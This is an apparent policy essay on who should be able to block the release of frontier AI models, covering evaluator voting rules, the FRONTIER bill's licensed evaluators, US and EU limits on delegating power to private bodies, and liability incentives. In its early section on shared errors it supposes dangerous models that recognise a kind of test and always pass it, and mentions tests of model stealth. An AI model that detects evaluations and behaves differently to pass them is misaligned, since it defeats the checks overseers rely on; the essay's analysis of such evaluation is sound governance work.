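If the harm is 100 times the loss from blocking, letting either evaluator block is the best of these rules and better than blocking every model. Blocking when two of three evaluators object works best when the harm is 3 or 20 times the loss, and it produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than relying on a single evaluator. These rules also settle disputes between evaluators, because everyone knows beforehand what a split vote means.

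The benefits of a second evaluator depend heavily on its errors being independent of the first's. If it runs the same test in the same way, it can only catch careless mistakes.

Partly shared errors are more likely. Suppose both evaluators use a kind of test that 20% of dangerous models recognise and always pass. Each evaluator catches 87.5% of the rest, and so 70% overall. If either may block a release, together they catch 79% of dangerous models instead of 91%, and adding more evaluators who use that kind of test could never raise this above 80%. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found a similar weakness within that one company's work. Its tests of a model's stealth were less independent than one would expect from their number.

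Evaluators can make their errors more independent by using different methods. One might attack the safeguards while another studies the model's internal workings or the developer's records of real use. A regulator that wants this variety can't require everyone to use a single standard test, even though that would make results easier to compare. The developer also has to give several organisations deep access, which takes time and exposes more of its secrets.

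## Should the evaluator, the government or the developer make the final decision?

A government should probably have the final say over stopping a release, with outside evaluators supplying most of the evidence. Evaluators are best placed to estimate how likely a model is to cause serious harm. But someone also has to decide how much risk the model's benefits justify, and expertise in testing models gives evaluators no special authority on that question. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, and companies can take it to court.

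If the government makes the final decision, officials could favour some companies and punish others. But giving a private evaluator a veto raises legal problems, because American and European law both limit the powers a government can hand to a private body.

### The case for the developer

A developer has often worked with its model for months by launch day, and it can switch off a dangerous function within hours without anyone's permission. It also knows what a delay would cost. Amodei, who wants binding regulation, accepts that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well.

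The Trump administration has mostly preferred to leave the decision with developers, through a voluntary review and a voluntary accord. One argument for this approach is that companies deciding for themselves will make different mistakes, whereas a single regulator's mistake affects them all.

A developer bears the commercial cost of waiting but only part of the harm from a bad release. Suppose a release would earn the developer 10 units and benefit its customers by another 5, with a 1% chance of a disaster that does 3,000 units of harm. The developer would go bankrupt after paying 500. It expects to gain 10 and lose 5, so it releases the model. Society as a whole expects to gain 15 and lose 30. Tougher liability wouldn't change the decision, because the developer can't pay more than it has.

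### The case for the evaluator

An evaluator can judge the same evidence as the developer without having a product to sell. It can also act more quickly than a government agency, which would first have to read the evaluator's report and understand any technical dispute.

Evaluators are not elected, so one with a veto and a very low threshold for using it could stop almost every frontier model without the public having any say. Many people who test AI do so because they worry about it, and some might want development to slow down whatever a particular test shows.

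A law could address this by fixing the threshold and letting the evaluator only apply it. That would work well for a simple condition, such as whether the developer ran a required test, but badly for the FRONTIER bill's standard, under which a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could apply that standard to the same results and disagree, so an evaluator applying it would still largely be setting the threshold.

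METR has asked for formal commitments on access, not a veto, so the release decision would stay with others.

### The case for the government

Amodei thinks the risks of frontier AI are now clear enough that the government should be able to block a release in light of an outside assessment. He takes the FAA as his example, and compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if companies make them badly. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic favoured transparency laws, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and early rules might have missed the important ones.

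A government can bind every company, including one that would never sign a contract with an evaluator. It can also use classified information, such as intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model. Sexton points out that private evaluators would find this information harder to get.

He also describes the drawbacks. CAISI's budget is $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. Developers release models every few months, while agencies can take years to make a decision. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. He proposes giving CAISI at least $100 million a year, whether it or private evaluators do the vetting.

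More money would help regulators build expertise, but it wouldn't make officials willing to act. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, but it waited until after the second.

### Could a government misuse the power?

The officials who could block a company's model may also be its customers or its political opponents. Before the Commerce Department forced Fable offline, Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had broken down. Sexton asks whether the administration was already inclined to punish the company. He doesn't show that it was, but the government published so little about its reasons that outsiders can't rule it out.

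Favouritism could also lead officials to let a friendly company release a dangerous model. This would be harder to notice, because there would be no order for anyone to challenge.

Amodei wants to limit the government's power to the four risks he names and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The limit would make it harder for officials to block a model because they disliked its political answers. They could still apply a legitimate rule selectively, for instance by acting on one company's weak safeguards and ignoring another's. To prevent this, a law could require the agency to run the same tests on all comparable models and explain any difference in treatment.

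The U.S. House of Representatives bill has some protections of this kind. Congressional committees would get a copy of every stop order, with the reasons for it, within three days. But the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would have to consult only the under secretary for AI security, whom the Secretary appoints, and could ignore the advice. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

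The June draft of the legislation spread the power more widely. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. A single official friendly to the developer couldn't have buried the finding. An ambitious attorney general might have brought a weak case for publicity, but a judge would have had to agree before the release was blocked.

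### Licensed private evaluators

Amodei leaves open whether a government agency or private organisations should do the testing. In the private version, which he calls "regulatory markets", the government sets standards, then licenses and inspects private bodies that check whether companies meet them. Those bodies can compete to develop better methods.

Hadfield says she and colleagues at Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model, developed it a decade ago. She argues against simply paying CAISI to run the tests, because adequate tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The best independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. She expects licensing to bring investment and talent into the field. Fathom supports the FRONTIER bill for similar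 reasons and describes it as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

The bill would allow competition over methods. Each applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own tests and measures and explain how it would keep them up to date. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if new technology made the methods obsolete.

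This kind of market works only if the government can tell good evaluators from bad ones. It could compare two car-inspection firms by counting crashes among the cars they approved, but catastrophes from AI may be so rare that a careless IVO looks as good as a careful one for years. The bill would partly address this by letting the under secretary order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If a different IVO did this for a random sample of models, the checks would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

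Sexton worries that IVOs could become rubber stamps because the companies they assess would pay them, but he also thinks private evaluators could protect decisions from White House interference. The FRONTIER bill would provide only some of that protection, because the Secretary would still decide whether to stop a model. Giving the IVO the final decision would protect decisions more, but it would raise constitutional problems.

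### US limits on private power

The private nondelegation doctrine restricts Congress's ability to give a private evaluator the final decision. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* traces the doctrine to *Carter v. Carter Coal Company*, a 1936 Supreme Court case about a law that let most of the coal producers in a region set labour terms for the rest, who were their competitors. An AI evaluator that a rival developer owned or funded would raise the same problem.

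The government can still use private help. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the use of a private company to help run a federal fund for phone and internet services. Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) quotes the majority's reasoning that an agency "may enlist private parties to give it recommendations" while it "retains decision-making power". According to *Article I Leading Case*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, the Court ruled this way partly because the FCC appoints the company's board.

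#### The horse-racing case

A dispute over horse racing is a closer parallel to an evaluator's veto, because the private body could impose penalties. In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, objected that the FTC had no power to reject a rule merely because it disagreed with the policy. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules, and the court accepted this.

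Enforcement remained a problem. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that the nonprofit couldn't investigate, search, fine and sue people without the FTC's agreement. The FTC could overturn a penalty later, but penalties normally applied in the meantime. One veterinarian got a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban for leaving two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer, and the FTC declined to review his case.

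The court compared this to letting car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. The enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law. A developer could make the same argument about an evaluator's veto, because even if the Commerce Department could lift a block after a week, the evaluator would already have stopped the launch.

Other courts disagree. The Sixth Circuit upheld the nonprofit's enforcement powers because the FTC can write rules to control how it uses them, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). The Eighth Circuit reached the same result in 2024, but the Supreme Court has since told it to reconsider. Applied to AI, the reasoning of the Fifth and Sixth Circuits would probably give these answers:

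| Evaluator's power under a law | Fifth Circuit | Sixth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Refers a danger to an agency, which decides | Lawful | Lawful |
| Blocks a release at once; the agency controls the rules and can lift the block | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |
| Blocks a release and the agency can't intervene | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |

The Supreme Court may settle part of the dispute. In September 2026 the Supreme Court Report, which tracks the court's cases, listed a pending petition on whether Congress had to follow the Constitution's rules for appointing government officers when it gave the nonprofit these powers. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the nonprofit's directors are officers, because otherwise the government could avoid constitutional limits by giving its powers to private companies.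 If the court agreed, the president, a department head or a court might have to appoint the people who ran an IVO with a veto, which would make the IVO much less independent of politics.

#### Ways round the problem

A veto in a contract wouldn't raise this issue, because the developer would be giving up its own power rather than receiving an order from the government. But the developer can refuse to sign the contract.

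Congress could also require each new model to have a certificate from any licensed evaluator, much as listed companies need audited accounts. A court might see one evaluator's refusal as less like a government order if the developer could apply to another evaluator or go straight to the agency. But a refusal protects the public less when the developer can easily go elsewhere.

A third possibility is for Congress to require a fixed waiting period between a major new model's evaluation and its release, whatever the evaluation's result. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must similarly notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. The delay would give the agency time to read the evaluator's report and issue a stop order, without a private body using the government's power.

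### The EU's Meroni doctrine

EU law has a similar limit, from the 1958 case *Meroni v High Authority*. The High Authority, a predecessor of the European Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steel companies to subsidise scrap metal, and an Italian company challenged its bill. The court said the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could supervise their use strictly against objective criteria, but it could not delegate broad discretion over policy. The private bodies also had to follow the rules that would have bound the High Authority itself, such as the duty to give reasons.

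In 2014 the court did uphold the European securities regulator's power to ban certain trades in an emergency, because the legislation set detailed conditions and courts could review the decisions. But that regulator is a public body, so the judgment doesn't clearly support giving similar power to a private evaluator.

If the Commission gave an evaluator a veto over any model with unacceptable risk, the evaluator would have to weigh harms against benefits, which looks like the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids the Commission to delegate. A power to delay a model's release until the developer completed a listed test would be easier to defend. The AI Act avoids this problem by having outside experts advise the Commission, which makes the final decision.

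European law allows some private gatekeepers, such as the private notified bodies that can refuse certificates for medical devices. National authorities designate and supervise these bodies, and legislation sets the requirements they apply. Such requirements are much harder to write for the acceptable risk from a frontier model than for a breast implant.

Referral is therefore the safer choice in both the United States and Europe. The evaluator reports a finding, and a public authority makes the decision and defends it in court. Referral takes longer, which is a good reason to give the authority a short deadline for answering each one.

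### Who can appeal?

The FRONTIER bill would let a developer challenge a stop order before the department and eventually in court. Nobody would have a similar right to challenge the Secretary's refusal to issue one. American courts rarely force an agency to use an enforcement power, so someone who feared harm from a model would probably have no way to get the refusal reversed.

This gives officials a reason to do nothing, since a stop order can lead to a lawsuit and ignoring a referral usually can't. Letting anyone sue over a refusal would go too far, because rivals could use the courts to delay each other. A narrower change would require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing and send the answer to Congress.

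### Immunity and the loss of a licence

An evaluator can also be wrong, but under the FRONTIER bill the victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and would lose if the IVO had met its legal obligations.

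Victims would probably get no compensation from an IVO that was merely careless, even if it overlooked something as obvious as the gap between PIP's gel purchases and its implant sales.

A small evaluator couldn't pay for a disaster that did $1 billion in damage and might not find an insurer willing to cover it, which is a good argument for immunity. Without protection, the most capable groups might refuse the work. Many evaluations would also need specialists, whom an IVO could hire as subcontractors. The bill makes subcontractors subject to the IVO's obligations but doesn't explicitly give them its immunity, so a group like SecureBio might still refuse.

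#### What this does to an evaluator's caution

The IVO would mainly fear losing its licence. Suppose the licence is worth $40 million in future fees, and criticising a model costs the IVO an average of $2.5 million because the client may leave. If the IVO clears a model with inadequate safeguards, the department has a 50% chance of finding out and revoking the licence. The IVO will then criticise a model when it thinks the chance of inadequate safeguards is above 12.5% (2.5 ÷ (0.5 × 40)). If the department finds only 10% of such mistakes, the threshold rises to 62.5%.

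Letting victims sue would make little difference to a small IVO. If it had $5 million in savings and risked losing them along with its licence, the 12.5% threshold would fall only to about 11%. A large consulting firm with billions in assets would have much more to lose, so immunity would reduce its caution more. The law could protect small nonprofits fully and make large firms pay damages up to a fixed limit.

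The licence rule has a different fault. It doesn't take into account whether the IVO did its job well, and even sound tests miss some dangers. In the earlier example, 1.7% of the models that passed the test were dangerous. At that rate, an evaluator that cleared 40 models would have about a 50% chance of clearing at least one dangerous one.

An IVO would keep its licence if it had recommended a fix that the developer didn't make, so it could protect itself by recommending a fix for every weakness it could think of. The developer and the officials who read the report would then have trouble telling which fixes mattered. But clients would resist this, since they could hire an IVO that asked for less.

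It would be better to investigate every serious miss but revoke the licence only if the IVO had used poor methods, hidden something or ignored a warning. The department would have to prove such misconduct, which takes more work than showing that a model failed. But if only three IVOs could test for biological weapons, officials might be reluctant to revoke any licence under the stricter rule of revoking after any serious miss, and the threat would do little to keep IVOs careful.
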